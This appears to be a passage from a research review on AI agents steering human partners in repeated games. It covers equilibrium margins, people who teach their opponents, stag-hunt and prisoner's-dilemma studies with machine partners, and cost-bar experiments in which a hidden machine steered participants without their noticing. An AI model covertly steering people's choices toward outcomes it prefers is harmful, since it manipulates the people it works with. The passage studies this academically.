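The AI gets 13 in the Nash equilibrium, so leading is barely better than the equilibrium with the regret seen in the two-by-two session, and worse with the regret of a typical bidder. The mixture that plays row b 49 per cent of the time is even riskier, since its margin of 0.02 points is only about 0.2 per cent of the human's payoff. Nisan and Noti set their model so that differences of about 3 per cent start to matter to people. The percentages come from other games and may not carry over, but they suggest that an AI leading a real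 person should use a much wider margin than the theory requires.

### People who lead

Most theorems on leading assume a myopic human, but some people are not myopic. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues studied how people playing repeated games come to hold correct beliefs about each other. Some players became teachers, who chose actions to influence their opponent's beliefs and so bring about an outcome the teachers preferred. Pairs seemed more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium when one player taught.

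Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, reached a compatible result by fitting models to people's choices. They started with a model in which players respond only to their own past experience, then extended it to include sophisticated players alongside adaptive ones and to allow for teaching. The extended model described and predicted behaviour better. A later paper by Chong, Camerer and Ho, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, models games between one long-run player and a series of short-run players. It assumes that some long-run players are myopic, while others anticipate how the short-run players will learn and teach them accordingly.

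An AI that leads everyone in the same way will therefore meet some people who are trying to lead it, which could end in a standoff in a game like the battle of the sexes. There is weak evidence that people do try to lead machines. In *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*, people played the stag hunt on a board against software agents. One agent learned from its rewards and costs, while the others followed set strategies, such as always hunting hare. People took significantly longer over their moves against the agent that learned, and in games where they caught nothing, they also took longer routes across the board. The researchers suggest that people may have been trying to guide the agent towards stags, but people could also have found the agent confusing.

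### What the tasks leave out

The cost-bar experiments gave people far more feedback than most repeated games do. One 40-second trial contained 2,400 updates, and a technician who chose one label a day would need more than six years to get that many. Each person in the third experiment played for less than seven minutes in total, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the steering over weeks, or become harder to steer once they had formed a habit.

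Participants also had little reason to resist, since each was paid a flat 2 dollars regardless of the bar's height. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could have countered the machine by reasoning about its rule, but report that they saw no one do this. A person would first have had to realise that a hidden machine was following a rule and had a goal. Someone who knew that the machine was making the bar taller to serve that goal might have accepted an even taller bar for a while to change its behaviour, as a strategic human would in Schipper's game.

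When people do know they are playing a machine, they respond to more than the payoffs. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a partner before each of ten rounds and then chose whether to cooperate. Some partners were agents built on large language models, and the researchers told people which ones. People cooperated about as often with fair agents as with each other, but significantly less with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated. Partners changed every round, so nobody could gain later from teaching a partner. Each round was therefore a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which someone who cared only about their own payoff would have defected against every partner.

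What people want from a partner can also change as they get to know it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* observes that people often misjudge what a robot can do, and models their goals as changing while they find out. A robot may then have reason to choose an action because it shows the person what the robot can do. The cost-bar experiments exclude changing goals by design, since the formula for the person's cost stays the same.
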